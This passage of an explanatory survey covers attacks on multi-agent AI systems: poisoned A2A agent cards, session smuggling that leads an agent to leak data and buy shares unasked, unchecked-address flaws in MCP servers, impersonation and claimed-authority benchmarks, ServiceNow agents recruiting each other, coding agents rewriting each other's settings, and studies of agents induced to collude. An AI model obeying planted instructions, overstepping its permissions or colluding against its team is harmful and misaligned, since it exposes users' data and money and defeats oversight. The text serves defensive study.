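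The client also needs to know whose key to accept. A signature can include a web address for the matching key. If the client accepts any such address, an attacker can sign a false card with their own key and link to that key, and the signature will be valid. Ghumare writes that a signature protects the card's integrity, but the client must still decide whether to give work to the organisation behind the key.

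### An agent that wins every task

The April 2025 attack came from SpiderLabs, a team of security testers then at Trustwave and now part of LevelBlue. LevelBlue's *Agent In the Middle* gives it the same name that He and colleagues gave their attack on message channels, but the two work differently. The SpiderLabs attacker uses a false card to get the client to send messages to the attacker, rather than intercepting them.

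The tester set up a client and four dummy agents on one computer. One agent repeated text, one reported the weather and one converted currencies. The fourth, the rogue, claimed on its card that it could do everything well and told the client always to pick it. The tester then asked for the value of one pound in dollars. The client's model identified the currency converter as the most appropriate agent but chose the rogue because it was supposedly better overall.

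Winning the task gave the rogue agent control of the answer. A slightly wrong exchange rate might escape notice and affect later decisions.

LevelBlue's article describes a single question and gives no success rate. The card combined an exaggerated description with a direct order to choose the agent, so the test can't show whether exaggeration alone would have worked. Neither the description nor the order would have affected a routing table that sends currency questions to the currency converter.

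The attacker also needs a place on the client's list, either by breaking into a listed agent or by getting a new one added. Signatures help only in some of these cases. If an intruder rewrites a listed agent's card, the old signature no longer matches. But AG2's software can sign the card on the same server that publishes it, so an intruder who controls that server may be able to sign the new version too. Signatures also don't stop a fraudster who builds a new agent, because they can validly sign a card that exaggerates the agent's abilities.

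### Instructions hidden in a card

Besides attracting work, a poisoned card can make the client itself send out private data. Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning*, from March 2026, describes this happening in a simulated hotel booking. Keysight sells equipment and software for testing networks.

The client downloaded and stored the cards of all its remote agents before any user made a request. One card's description contained instructions from the attacker. A user then asked for a hotel room and supplied a name, a destination, travel dates and payment card details. To plan the work, the client gave its language model a prompt containing the user's request, all the stored cards and a list of available tools. One tool could send data to any web address.

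The model's plan was to send the complete booking, including the payment details, to the attacker's address and then pass the task to the hotel agent as usual. Every action used an approved tool, and the user could still get a room, so nothing would look wrong from the outside.

In Keysight's scenario, the poisoned agent card belonged to the hotel agent, which was going to receive the booking anyway, so the theft is less impressive. The same method would be more serious if the card belonged to a weather agent, for example. Because the client put every stored card into the prompt, the weather agent's owner might obtain payment details without the agent being assigned a task. Keysight did not test this variant and gives no success rate for the one it describes.

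As with Hardy's capabilities, the client could limit the damage by letting its tool for sending data reach only the addresses of agents it had already hired. A malicious hotel agent would still keep whatever it legitimately received through the booking.

### Session smuggling

Unlike a card, which is fixed text, a remote agent can hold a conversation and adapt to the replies. In late 2025 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed how an attack it called agent session smuggling exploits this. The client sends an ordinary request, and the malicious remote agent inserts its own questions or instructions before returning the answer the client expected.

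In both of the team's demonstrations, the client was a financial assistant and the malicious remote agent was a research assistant. In the first, a user asked to see an investment portfolio and then requested a briefing on AI market news. The financial assistant passed the second request to the research assistant, which replied with a series of harmless-looking questions. The financial assistant answered them, gradually revealing its instructions, its tools and their input formats, and the user's earlier conversation. Its activity log contained seventeen entries between the original request and the briefing, all from the smuggled exchange.

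In the second demonstration, the research assistant told the financial assistant that the news request involved further processing. The financial assistant then used its stock-buying tool to buy 10 shares that the user hadn't asked for. The log contains four extra actions between the request and the news summary. This attack assumes that the research assistant knows which tools the client has, which it could learn from public information or by running the first attack.

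The user received the expected news in both cases. The researchers could see the extra turns because their developer interface displayed every internal action, but an ordinary chatbot would probably show only the final answer. When Palo Alto Networks published these results, it had not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack. The demonstrations show that the attacks can succeed, but the company didn't report how often they did.

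#### What the extra turns add

Many of the risks in A2A have close equivalents for a single agent that uses MCP. Palo Alto Networks lists hidden instructions in descriptions, lookalikes with similar names, trusted services that later become malicious, and inputs designed to extract private data. An agent that chooses among tools could be misled by an exaggerated tool description, much as the SpiderLabs client was misled by an exaggerated agent card.

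Palo Alto Networks argues that session smuggling is different because MCP servers usually handle each call separately and don't run a language model, whereas an A2A agent can remember the conversation and plan its next question. This describes typical servers fairly, but a malicious MCP server could also run a model and adjust its replies from one call to the next. A2A therefore only makes the attack more convenient, by giving the attacker a conversation as part of normal use.

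The demonstrations also do not show whether the attacker needs several turns. A single answer containing both the news and an instruction to buy shares would be an ordinary indirect prompt injection, and the researchers did not compare their multi-turn attack with one. They cite earlier work in which people defeated models' defences over several turns, but those people were talking to the model directly. Testing both attacks with the same client, tools and goal would show how much difference the extra turns make.

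#### Confirmation and topic checks

Palo Alto Networks' main proposed defence is to pause before a sensitive action and ask the user to confirm it. The request should come from a fixed part of the interface, or a separate notification, so that no language model can change its wording. This would probably have prevented the share purchase. It wouldn't have prevented the first attack unless the client also treated its replies to the research assistant as sensitive, and asking the user to approve every reply would defeat the purpose of delegation.

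Another proposal is to record the purpose of the user's request and compare each new turn with it. Buying shares has little to do with summarising the news, so this check might catch the second attack. A question about the user's investments is harder to judge, because a research assistant could plausibly need that information to write a relevant briefing. The alignment checks that the false error defeated had the same weakness.

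Palo Alto Networks also recommends showing users the client's activity and asking remote agents for signed cards. It acknowledges that signatures can't stop a trusted agent from turning malicious.

### Agents that spend money

The research assistant got the financial assistant to spend the user's money using its existing permission to trade, so it didn't have to break into a payment system. This made the financial assistant a confused deputy. In Keysight's simulation, the client likewise had the payment details because the user had supplied them for a real booking.

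A2A leaves payment to other protocols. Ghumare describes work by Google Cloud and PayPal on a layer that authorises payments alongside A2A. Such a layer can help only with the part of a purchase that it can check. If the firm approves a payment of up to £500 to a named freight company, checking the amount and the recipient would stop a remote agent from adding £200 to a £400 bill or redirecting the money to another account.

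But the deception may happen before anyone approves a payment. A false card could lead the supervisor to hire an expensive company when a cheaper one was available. During the task, the remote agent could also ask about the firm's budget, supposedly to find a suitable service, and then quote exactly £500. The payment would satisfy every condition, even though the attacker had used the firm's budget to set the price.

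Delivery presents a similar problem. The remote agent itself marks an A2A task as completed, so that status does not prove that the goods were delivered. If the client's software releases payment based on that status alone, a dishonest seller can collect the money without delivering. The software needs evidence from another source, such as the recipient.

### Whether A2A has a flaw of its own

LevelBlue, Keysight and Palo Alto Networks all sell security products or services, which gives them a reason to emphasise the dangers. Keysight added its attack to its own testing software, and the session-smuggling article ends with a description of the company's products. Yet Palo Alto Networks says its attack does not reveal a vulnerability in A2A, and LevelBlue writes that the problem is not necessarily the protocol's fault.

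Palo Alto Networks reasons that session smuggling would work over any protocol that lets agents hold a conversation, as long as the agents trust each other by default. Its companion article, *Safeguarding AI Agents*, also attributes the main risks to how developers implement and use A2A. The article credits a team at Google, which created A2A, so it isn't a fully independent assessment.

The argument is sound for session smuggling. A malicious research assistant can have a genuine certificate and a correctly signed card, so stricter checks on either would not stop its questions. A protocol could not easily forbid the questions either, because legitimate agents also need to ask for missing information.

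It is less convincing for attacks that replace or alter a card. A2A had offered signed cards for about seven months when *Agent-SD-JWT* (2026), a proposal for a different card format, listed the lack of cryptographic verification of agents' identities as a weakness of current A2A implementations. That criticism is too broad as a description of the standard, but it applies to any implementation that doesn't use signed cards, because the standard makes signing optional.

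A2A's authentication rules protect the remote agent more than the client, although the client was the victim in all three companies' demonstrations. A remote agent must authenticate every client request, but a client may give a remote agent work without checking a signature or certificate. Optional verification is a real but narrow weakness, because compulsory checks would make it harder to impersonate an honest company but would do little about a dishonest company that uses its own name.

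Compulsory signing would also require every small provider to manage keys, and clients would still need a list of signers they trust. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* lists registries and security best practices among the plans for the protocol, so some of this work is still to be done.

### MCP servers that fetch unchecked addresses

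A2A explicitly guards against one old attack. A client can give the remote agent a web address where it should send updates on a long task. A malicious client might give an address inside the agent's network, which would make the agent contact a system that outsiders can't reach. To prevent this, the specification advises remote agents to refuse private network addresses. Many developers of MCP servers did not take the same precaution.

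The attack is called server-side request forgery (SSRF). A server accepts an address from outside and sends a request to it without checking where the address leads. The server is another confused deputy, because it can reach internal systems that the attacker can't. On a rented cloud computer, one of these systems may return credentials for the owner's account. With MCP, the address comes from an agent, so an attacker may be able to choose the address by planting instructions in something the agent reads.

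A server should check the destination address when it connects and again after every redirect, because a single check beforehand isn't enough. A permitted website can redirect the request to an internal system. In DNS rebinding, a domain name can point to a public computer during the check and to a private one a moment later.

Web developers have known about SSRF for years. According to *OLD BUG, NEW DELIVERY* (2026), a security blog post from May, none of this experience seems to have reached the developers of MCP servers. It cites a BlueRock Security scan of more than 7,000 servers on the public internet, in which 36.7% were affected, which would be over 2,500 servers.

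Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent researcher, reported the flaw to several organisations. *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists five that had fixed it by early October: Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang. Mohiuddin said that five US federal government servers, including one for veterans' claims, still had unresolved problems.

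The Google case is the best documented. Google's *Server-Side Request Forgery via Unrestricted HTTP Redirection in MCP Toolbox* (2026) is the official record of the flaw, CVE-2026-14540, and credits Mohiuddin with finding it. Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases sanitized user input but followed any redirect without checking its final destination. An attacker, or a malicious prompt hidden in data, could therefore direct the toolbox's requests to internal systems. The flaw affected versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0. Google's fix added lists of allowed and blocked addresses and protection against DNS rebinding.

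Google rated the flaw's severity 8.0 out of 10, which counts as high. NVD's *CVE-2026-14540 Detail* (2026), the US government's page on the flaw, had no separate rating at the end of July. exploitDog's *CVE-2026-14540* (2026) later listed a score of 6.1 under an older version of the rating system, which weighs the factors differently. The official record contained no reports that anyone had exploited the flaw.

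The details of the other cases come mainly from Mohiuddin. JPMorgan's server had two tools for fetching documents. One checked each address against a list of permitted websites, while the other fetched any address. JPMorgan had adapted the software from an Amazon project that never fetched addresses supplied by the caller, so the flaw appeared only in JPMorgan's version. Mohiuddin rated the flaw as medium and says the bank confirmed and fixed it. Weaviate restricted the addresses in one of its modules to Google's services. The French server, which gives agents access to the country's open data, had fetched addresses that came from other parties.

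### The wider claim of protocol pivoting

Mohiuddin sees these flaws as part of a larger problem. In May 2026, *Protocol Pivoting* (2026) presented what it called a new class of attack, in which an attacker uses access gained through one agent protocol to obtain powers that only another provides. In the paper's three scenarios, an attacker moves from MCP to A2A by exploiting the trust between agents, moves from A2A to MCP by impersonating an agent, or plants text through one protocol that changes an agent's behaviour in another.

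A month later, Mohiuddin described a complete attack in *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026), a draft he submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. Applied to the freight example, it would take four steps:

1. An agent at the firm reads a page that contains planted instructions.
2. The instructions lead it to use an MCP tool on one of the firm's internal systems.
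3. The agent delegates a task through A2A to a second agent, which trusts the order because of who sent it.
4. The second agent negotiates with an outside company in the first agent's name.

Mohiuddin predicted in May that, if the problem was structural, unconnected teams would all make the same mistake. He regards the later fixes at Google, JPMorgan and the French government as confirmation. The fixes do show that different teams built MCP servers that fetched unchecked addresses. But if more than a third of public servers have this flaw, anyone who examines enough of them will find it at several unconnected organisations. The same fixes would also have been needed if developers had forgotten a familiar precaution.

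The repairs that Stanciuc describes in detail did not involve a second agent or A2A. They restricted the addresses that one server could contact, which would interrupt the four-step attack wherever the second step depends on an unchecked address. The draft also includes no test of the whole sequence. Mohiuddin tried his scanning tool only on servers built to contain known flaws, and he says he makes no claim about its performance on servers in real use. He presents movement between protocols as a subject for further analysis.

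Protocol pivoting can also reasonably be called ordinary prompt injection. The four-step attack begins with a planted instruction, and in every later step an agent acts on the attacker's behalf using authority it already has. If the first agent ignored the instruction, the later steps would not happen. A single agent with both an internal database tool and a way to contact outside companies could cause the same harm after reading the same page.

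The term still identifies a practical difficulty. If one team secures the firm's MCP servers and another secures its A2A connections, neither may notice that an order sent through A2A began as text from an MCP tool. Correct address checks wouldn't solve this, because the first agent might misuse an internal system that it is allowed to contact. To test Mohiuddin's wider claim, researchers would need a system whose MCP servers already check addresses properly. They could then measure how often a planted instruction reaches the second agent and compare the result with a single agent that has all the same tools.

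## From July 2025: posing as a supervisor or a trusted peer

In the chain of attacks that Mohiuddin described, the second agent accepts a harmful order because it trusts the sender. From July 2025, researchers measured the extent of this trust, and security testers exploited it in products that companies already use. Several of these attacks are called impersonation, a word that covers three different problems.

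An attacker with a stolen or forged credential, such as a password, token or signing key, can log in or sign messages as someone else, so the software records the wrong sender. An attacker without a credential can still claim a role in the text of a message, for example by writing that the administrator has approved a request. The software still records the correct account, so the claim can deceive only the model that reads it. An attacker can also deceive a real member of the system, which then passes on the attacker's instruction under its own name. The sender is genuine, but the receiver mistakes the attacker's instruction for a colleague's.

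| Defence | Stolen or forged credential | Role claimed in the text | Deceived peer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the login or signature | Catches a forgery but not a stolen key | Catches the claim if the software compares it with the account | No effect, because the sender is genuine |
| Ranking text by its source | No effect, because the message gets the victim's rank | Helps if the claim keeps the rank of its real author | Helps only if the text's origin survives the handover |
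| Asking a person to confirm | Fails if the impostor can answer | Fails if the attacker is the user | Helps if the person understands the request |
| Narrow permissions | Limit the harm to what the victim's account may do | Limit the harm to what the agent may do | Limit the harm to what the receiving agent may do |

A person on Discord posed as an agent's owner by using the owner's name, and the agent detected this only where it checked the account's ID.

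### A harmful command from a peer

In July 2025 researchers tested whether models that refuse a harmful command from a user will run it when another agent asks. They built three small systems. In the first, a user typed the command to an agent that could use a computer's terminal. In the second, an agent with the same access looked up documents, one of which contained the command in hidden text. In the third, one agent read the documents and passed the command to another agent that had terminal access. The command installed malware that gave an outsider control of the computer. Every agent had standing instructions to work securely.

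The models included GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several open models. The researchers later revised the study, so two sets of figures are in circulation:

| Source of the command | Models that ran it, first version | Models that ran it, later version |
|---|---|---|
| The user | 7 of 17 (41.2%) | 17 of 18 (94.4%) |
| A document | 9 of 17 (52.9%) | 15 of 18 (83.3%) |
| Another agent | 14 of 17 (82.4%) | 18 of 18 (100%) |

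The current figure for attacks through a peer is 100%, and papers that give 82.4% rely on the first version. The figure rose because the testing changed, not because the models became weaker. The first version gives one result per model for each attack. The later version gives results for six prompts per model, combining two messages with three forms of the command, and counts a model as vulnerable if any of the six worked.

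Counting attempts instead of models narrows the gap. The command ran in about 74% of attempts when the user typed it, 58% when it came from a document and 81% when it came from another agent. The gap also varied widely between models. Claude 4 Sonnet ran one of the six commands for a user and four for a peer, Llama 4 went from none to four, and GPT-4o ran four either way. In the first version, eight of the ten models that refused the user ran the command for the peer, but Gemini 2.5 Flash ran it for the user but not for the peer.

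The researchers say their design isolates trust between agents, but the wording of the requests also differed. The typed messages used odd spellings, capital letters and demands for immediate action, which might make a model suspicious, while the peer passed on only the command. The receiving agent's instructions also said that other agents would call on it, which gave it a reason to regard their requests as legitimate. A fairer test would have had a user send the same bare command. Some models probably do defer to peers, but the experiment can't show how much of the difference comes from deference.

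### Authority claimed in a request

Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues reported in *TAMAS*, a benchmark of attacks on teams of agents, that impersonation succeeded in 73% of cases. Their other attacks succeeded in 27% to 67% of cases. This first version, for a workshop, had 250 attacks in five scenarios (news, education, finance, healthcare and law) and covered five models and three team layouts.

The attacker in the benchmark is the user, who adds a phrase such as "As requested by the admin..." to a harmful request. Despite the name, no agent or account has a false identity. The 73% therefore measures how often a team acts on a user's claim of authority, and doesn't measure how teams respond to forged messages between agents.

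In November 2025 Kavathekar and colleagues published a larger version with 300 attacks of six types, tested on ten models. The table gives the average success rates across the ten models for claimed authority and for direct and indirect prompt injection.

| Layout | Claimed authority | Direct injection | Indirect injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 78.2% | 81.8% | 27.4% |
| Fixed rotation | 80.2% | 78.6% | 56.4% |
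| Agents choose who goes next | 82.0% | 67.6% | 51.8% |

Kavathekar and colleagues conclude that the attack works largely because agents prioritize people who seem to have authority. Their own figures leave room for doubt, because direct injection, which doesn't depend on a claim of authority, worked about as well in two of the three layouts. The comparison is rough, since the two attacks used different requests. Sending the same requests with and without the phrase would show what the phrase adds.

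The results fit a simpler explanation that the models gave more weight to the user's text than to text from tools. Under a supervisor, the same ten models followed a harmful instruction from the user about three times as often as one they came across while working. All of these models are old by now, and the newest dates from early 2025.

### A group chat that mostly resisted

*An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues, October 2026), a small study, found much lower success rates. The researchers put three agents in a group chat with a channel for human input, and the agents received the human's messages in the same way as each other's. One agent knew a secret and had been told not to reveal it. Most attempts to extract the secret failed. The agent revealed it once, and the other two did not repeat it. In further tests, the attackers tried to make the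 agents break a simple rule, such as a ban on a certain word or on numbers, and succeeded between 0% and 40% of the time.

The difference is more likely to come from the agents' instructions than from a more resistant model. The agents in the chat had a rule against the exact thing the attacker wanted, while those in the July 2025 study had only a general request to work securely. Qiao and colleagues used Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024. In the first version of the July 2025 study, it had refused the command hidden in a document but had run the malware for both the user and another agent.

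Qiao and colleagues ran each chat test only three to five times, so the rates are very uncertain. They also attacked a supervisor with several workers, one of which held a secret key. A single request to reveal the key failed in all five runs, but repeating it up to 15 times worked in three of five. This could happen even if repetition didn't change how the agents behaved. If each request had an independent 6% chance of working, one request would usually fail, and 15 would succeed about 60% of the time. In another test, the system read out a confidential settings file in two of five runs when asked plainly, and in all five when the request said the file was perfectly safe. With so few runs, that difference could be chance.

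### ServiceNow agents that recruit stronger agents

ServiceNow makes software that large companies use to handle support requests and other internal work. In November 2025 AppOmni, a security company, showed how anyone who could submit a support ticket could turn ServiceNow's AI agents, called Now Assist, against a company using them.

Aaron Costello, AppOmni's head of security research at the time, set up an account that could create tickets but couldn't read other people's. Costello used it to submit a ticket, and in the description instructed any agent that read it to copy the text of a confidential ticket into this one, and to find another agent if it couldn't. An administrator then asked an agent to categorise the new ticket. That agent could only read and summarise tickets, so it recruited one that could edit them. The second agent copied the confidential text into Costello's ticket,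 where Costello could read it.

Both agents had the administrator's permissions because Now Assist agents normally work with the permissions of whoever starts the conversation. The author of the planted text lacked those permissions, so this is another confused deputy case. In other tests, Costello got agents to email records to an outsider and to give a user administrator rights. ServiceNow's prompt injection protection was on throughout.

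By default, the software put all agents on the same channel into one team and let them discover each other, so they could recruit each other without any setup by the customer. ServiceNow told AppOmni that it intended this behaviour, and it clarified its documentation. Costello blamed the settings, telling The Hacker News (2025) that the finding was alarming "because it isn't a bug in the AI".

A single agent able to both read and edit tickets could have done the same damage. But an administrator who saw only the categorising agent's own tools would have judged that agent harmless. Dividing tools among agents gives no protection if any agent can use another's tools by sending it a request.

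AppOmni recommends requiring the user's approval before powerful tools run, and putting agents into separate teams so that agents with harmless jobs can't call on agents with dangerous ones. It also sells a product that monitors ServiceNow's agents.

### A shared secret and an email address

In January 2026 AppOmni disclosed a flaw in the same software that let an attacker impersonate a user. ServiceNow had added connections that let other companies' agents talk to its own, and all its customers' systems accepted the same secret for these connections. Anyone with the secret could supply a user's email address, and the software would treat them as that user without asking for a password or a second proof of identity.

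AppOmni says this alone would have been a fairly small problem, because an impostor could have sent misleading messages to support staff but wouldn't have seen the replies. The danger came from an agent that ServiceNow shipped to every customer, which could create records of almost any kind. Posing as an administrator, Costello told the agent to create a new account and give it administrator rights.

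The agent asked for confirmation before each of the two actions. Costello couldn't see the questions but sent approvals anyway, and the software accepted them as the administrator's. User approval, AppOmni's main remedy for the recruitment attack, gave no protection here because the attacker had taken over the user's identity. Requiring a second proof of identity at the start would have stopped the attack.

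AppOmni reported the flaw, CVE-2025-12420, on 23 October 2025. ServiceNow fixed it a week later by changing the secret and removing the agent. AppOmni calls it the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found up to then. Security Boulevard's *AppOmni Surfaces BodySnatcher AI Agent Security Flaw Affecting ServiceNow Apps* (2026) reported no cases of exploitation, and a mid-January assessment in the vulnerability database GCVE lists none.

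The attack shows what an old-fashioned login flaw can lead to when the login controls access to an agent. It needed only one powerful agent, so it isn't evidence that teams of agents are more vulnerable than single agents.

### Coding agents that change each other's settings

Agents can also influence each other without exchanging messages. Programmers often run two coding agents on the same project, for instance to have one review the other's work. Each agent keeps files on the computer that list its tools, permissions and standing instructions.

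The security researcher Johann Rehberger had shown earlier in 2025 that planted text could make a coding agent loosen its own restrictions by editing these files. Several companies then stopped their agents from changing their own settings without permission. Willison (2025) pointed out that September that running a second agent made the attack possible again.

*Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation*, a post on Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, demonstrates an attack on GitHub Copilot and Claude Code. Text planted in the project makes Copilot add a malicious tool server to Claude Code's settings. The next time the programmer starts Claude Code, it loads the new settings and runs the attacker's code. Claude Code could then loosen Copilot's restrictions.

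Claude Code treats the settings as the programmer's own. It does not detect that Copilot wrote the file, so it is not deferring to a peer. Signing messages would not help, because the agents don't send each other any messages. Rehberger advises keeping each agent's settings where other agents can't reach them, and asking the programmer before an agent writes to such files.

Microsoft, which owns GitHub, decided that the demonstrated attack was not severe enough to fix immediately. In *Privilege Escalation via Confused Deputies in Coding Agents*, Kaplan (March 2026) reported finding the same attack independently and explained why it still worked even though agents had become better at protecting their own settings.

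### Training models to rank their sources

AI companies' main response is to train models to obey some sources over others. *What's in Your Agent's Context?* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's ranking, which gives each piece of the model's input one of five labels. From most to least trusted, they are system, developer, user, assistant and tool. Anthropic and Google use similar rankings with four levels. If a web page tells the agent to delete a file, the instruction arrives with the "tool" label, and the model should not let it override the user's request.

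This ranking has no place for a fellow agent, so the harness, the software that assembles the model's input, has to give that agent's messages one of the existing labels. *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that coding harnesses pass a delegated task to the sub-agent as a message from the user. The A2A protocol similarly labels a client agent's messages "user".

He, Chen and colleagues tested the consequences on Codex with GPT-5.5. The attacker controlled a code repository and wanted Codex to start a server that would let outsiders run commands on the computer, which was obvious from the server's code. When the attacker used a file in the repository to ask the main agent to start the server, it inspected the code and refused. When the attacker used the file to ask the main agent to delegate the job, it did so, and the sub-agent started the server.

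The new label may not explain the whole difference. The main agent had inspected the server before it refused, while the sub-agent began with an empty history and ran the server straight away. Giving a fresh sub-agent the same short request with the "tool" label would separate the label's effect from that of the missing history.

He, Chen and colleagues tried the attack on six coding harnesses with 13 goals, including stealing data, damaging files and running hostile code, and achieved every goal on every harness. The attack also defeated the automatic reviewers that some harnesses use to approve or block risky actions. Once the planted text had become a user message, the attack succeeded in 97.3% of runs on average. The overall success rate is lower if the main agent sometimes declines to delegate. A variant that put the planted text into a new sub-agent's standing instructions, which rank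 above user messages, worked in 80.3% of attempts.

Agents on 2026 models still carry out harmful requests that another agent passes on, but much of this shouldn't be called deference to peers, because the harness had wrongly labelled the request in the sub-agent's input as the user's. A model that ranked its sources perfectly would make the same mistake. Better training could make the problem worse by making the model more obedient to anything labelled "user".

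Text can also rise in rank without delegation. Li and colleagues examined 12 harnesses, including Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI, and found 282 input sources that an attacker could exploit. Many agents give memory files, skill descriptions or even folder names a higher rank than the web page where an attack starts. If an instruction gets the agent to copy it into such a file, it can return with more authority in a later session, sometimes in a different project. Rehberger's attack uses the same route between two agents. Li and colleagues reported their findings to all the developers, and new versions of Codex and Gemini CLI include countermeasures.

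### Distrusting peers and narrowing their permissions

A stricter approach is to treat messages from other agents as untrusted input, like web pages. The harness would give a delegated task the rank of the least trusted text that went into it. In the Codex test, the request to start the server would have kept its "tool" label, giving the sub-agent more reason to refuse.

Defending a worker is difficult because it has to follow somebody's instructions. In the invoice example, the supervisor's order to the executor combines the user's request with figures from the supplier's page. If the executor treats the whole order as untrusted, it may refuse to send a legitimate email. If it treats the whole order as the user's, a planted address gains the user's authority. The harness could send the user's original words separately, ranked as the user's, and let the executor use the supervisor's message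 only to fill in the details. That would expose an order to start a server the user hadn't asked for, but it would be less useful against a false address for the accounts office, which looks like one of the details.

Narrow permissions can protect a system even when the model doesn't recognise the attack. If ServiceNow's categorising agent could pass on only the ticket it was working on, and the editing agent could open only that ticket, the planted text could not have led them to the confidential one. Similarly, a coding agent that can write only to the project's own code can't change another agent's settings. The drawback is that administrators have to plan every combination of agents in advance, which they avoid when agents can recruit each other freely.

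The July 2025 researchers also tested narrower permissions on three models by replacing the terminal with a tool meant only to check whether another computer responds. A single agent still ran the malware, because it copied into the tool the attacker's entire text, including a command hidden after the computer's address. Adding a second agent stopped the attack on all three models, because that agent picked out the address and ignored the rest. The attack worked again on all three when the researchers gave the second agent a file-search program, because that program can also run commands on the files it finds.

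## From February 2026: inducing agents to collude

In the ServiceNow attack, planted text led one agent to recruit another, which simply carried out the request. A more ambitious attacker could try induced collusion, which means using prompts, persuasion or a private channel to make two or more agents pursue a shared goal hidden from the rest of the system.

Agents that collude can get past checks that might catch one compromised agent. Suppose the firm in the invoice example adds an agent that checks the supplier's prices independently. The checker can contradict a false price if an attacker controls only the reader, but if the two agents collude, the checker confirms it. Agents can also collude without an attacker, because of their training or rewards, and then there is no intruder or planted text to find. Some researchers study models that hide messages to each other in ordinary-looking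 text, but the experiments below mostly concern agents that write to each other openly.

### Measuring a hidden goal

In *COLOSSEUM*, published in February 2026 and later revised, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues measured collusion in teams of agents that are supposed to cooperate. Each team works on a problem with a known scoring rule. In one problem, the agents divide up software tickets, and the team scores more for finishing many important tickets and less when two agents claim the same one. In the others, the agents schedule meetings or run hospital departments that share patients and supplies. The agents first discuss the problem, and then each makes its own choices.

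The whole team should maximise an objective F_n, but the coalition has a hidden objective F_c. The harm is the loss in F_n compared with the same team working normally. Nakamura and colleagues describe a colluding agent as if it were maximising a mixture of the two:

(1 − λ)F_n + λF_c.

Here λ runs from 0, for an agent that serves only the team, to 1, for one that serves only the coalition. The agents never calculate λ. The researchers influence it through the prompt's wording, then judge from the agents' messages and choices how far they actually served the coalition.

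Suppose the team can divide the tickets in two ways. Option A matches tickets to everyone's skills and scores F_n = 10 and F_c = 0. Option B reserves the easiest tickets for the coalition and scores F_n = 7 and F_c = 6. The mixed score is 10 − 10λ for A and 7 − λ for B, so the coalition switches to B once λ passes 1/3. The team then loses 3 points, whether λ is 0.4 or 1. Below 1/3, the coalition still chooses A, even if it gives the hidden goal some weight.

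The framework also measures who benefits. An agent's regret is the number of points it could have gained by changing only its own choice. Coalition advantage is the average regret of the other agents minus the average regret of the coalition members. If the others could each have gained 4 points and the coalition members 1 point each, the advantage is 3. Separately, a language model reads the conversation and rates the evidence of collusion from 0 to 5.

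### A private channel on nineteen models

In the main experiment, Nakamura and colleagues gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel. They ran one version with no suggestion of collusion in the prompt, and another in which they told the two agents that they belonged to a secret coalition and should maximise its joint reward. The table compares both versions with teams that had only a public channel.

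| Version | Models with a higher coalition advantage | Models with a conversation score at least 1 point higher |
|---|---|---|
| Private channel only | 11 of 19 | 2 of 19 |
| Private channel and instruction to collude | 15 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

According to the paper's abstract, most models tend to collude without prompting. The figure of 11 in 19 supports this only weakly. If the channel had no effect and each model were equally likely to score above or below zero, 11 or more would still score above zero about a third of the time. On average, the private channel raised coalition advantage by 0.31, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19, so the true effect could be zero or negative. In an appendix, Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge this and describe unprompted collusion as mainly a matter of communication.

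They did find a significant effect for GPT-4.1 mini when they extended its test from 10 to 50 problems. But they had picked that model because its first result was high, and they call the finding exploratory.

The conversation score rose more reliably, by 0.51 points on average, but even that increase may partly reflect ordinary teamwork. In the paper's example of unprompted collusion, one agent privately tells another which task it is taking, explains that the task suits its skills, and suggests that they avoid duplicates, as a cooperative agent should. The experiment also can't separate the effect of secrecy from that of having an extra channel.

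### Collusion on paper

Agents that agree to collude don't always act on the agreement, a pattern that Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". In one test, two of six agents running on Kimi K2 had instructions to collude over the software tickets. They gained no significant advantage, even when they could choose first, and they passed up better tickets. More aggressive prompts that encouraged deception helped the coalition less than a simple instruction to maximise its joint reward.

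Nakamura and colleagues suggest that such attempts may fail because the agents coordinate badly or because no useful action is available. The mixed objective allows for another explanation, since with λ at 0.2 in the ticket example, agents might discuss favouring each other and still choose option A.

A study that scores only conversations would count this as successful collusion, and could miss a coalition that gains an advantage through messages that look harmless. Across the nineteen models, the change in conversation score did not correlate significantly with the change in coalition advantage, with or without the instruction to collude. The scores may also depend on a model's style. Adding a private channel raised the score for the wordier Claude Sonnet 4.5 but not for Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose agents wrote tersely.

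Scoring only the team's result has the opposite weakness. In the hospital problem, coalitions that included the agent distributing scarce supplies could favour themselves while leaving the hospital's overall result close to normal, so the loss in F_n alone would not have revealed them. Coalition advantage can detect such cases, but researchers must know which agents belong to the coalition to calculate it.

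### Goals, persuasion and layout

Coalitions that included the supply agent achieved their goals more reliably than those without it. When such a coalition tried to damage the whole hospital system, normalised regret rose from 0.04–0.09 in normal operation to 0.16–0.30. Coalitions of departments alone had fewer ways to cause harm. When they had the same goal, regret was 0.13–0.20 on GPT models and only 0.07 on Kimi K2. An attacker therefore gains more by recruiting an agent that others depend on, and Nakamura and colleagues recommend monitoring such agents more closely.

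The researchers also told coalitions to influence their colleagues by presenting bad choices as helpful, claiming authority, or offering favours. They conclude that persuasion generally helps a coalition and that misleading advice works most consistently, but their detailed results are less clear. Across three models, three layouts and the three tactics, persuasion lowered the coalition's average regret in 13 of 27 combinations and raised it in 14. Misleading advice and claims of authority each helped in five of nine combinations, although misleading advice did less harm when it failed. Claims of authority sometimes more than doubled the coalition's regret because both members went after the same ticket. Each combination ran with only five random seeds, so the differences between tactics could easily be due to chance.

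Repetition had a clearer effect. In the meeting problem, several agents falsely claimed that one colleague was away all week. In most communication layouts, the more agents repeated the claim, the more the others believed it. The false claim harmed the team's schedule less than it distorted beliefs, because a false belief affects the schedule only if it changes a decision. When each liar spread a different claim, fewer agents believed the claims but the schedules got worse. Belief stayed low where all agents could talk to each other or shared a hub, because they could compare what they had heard.

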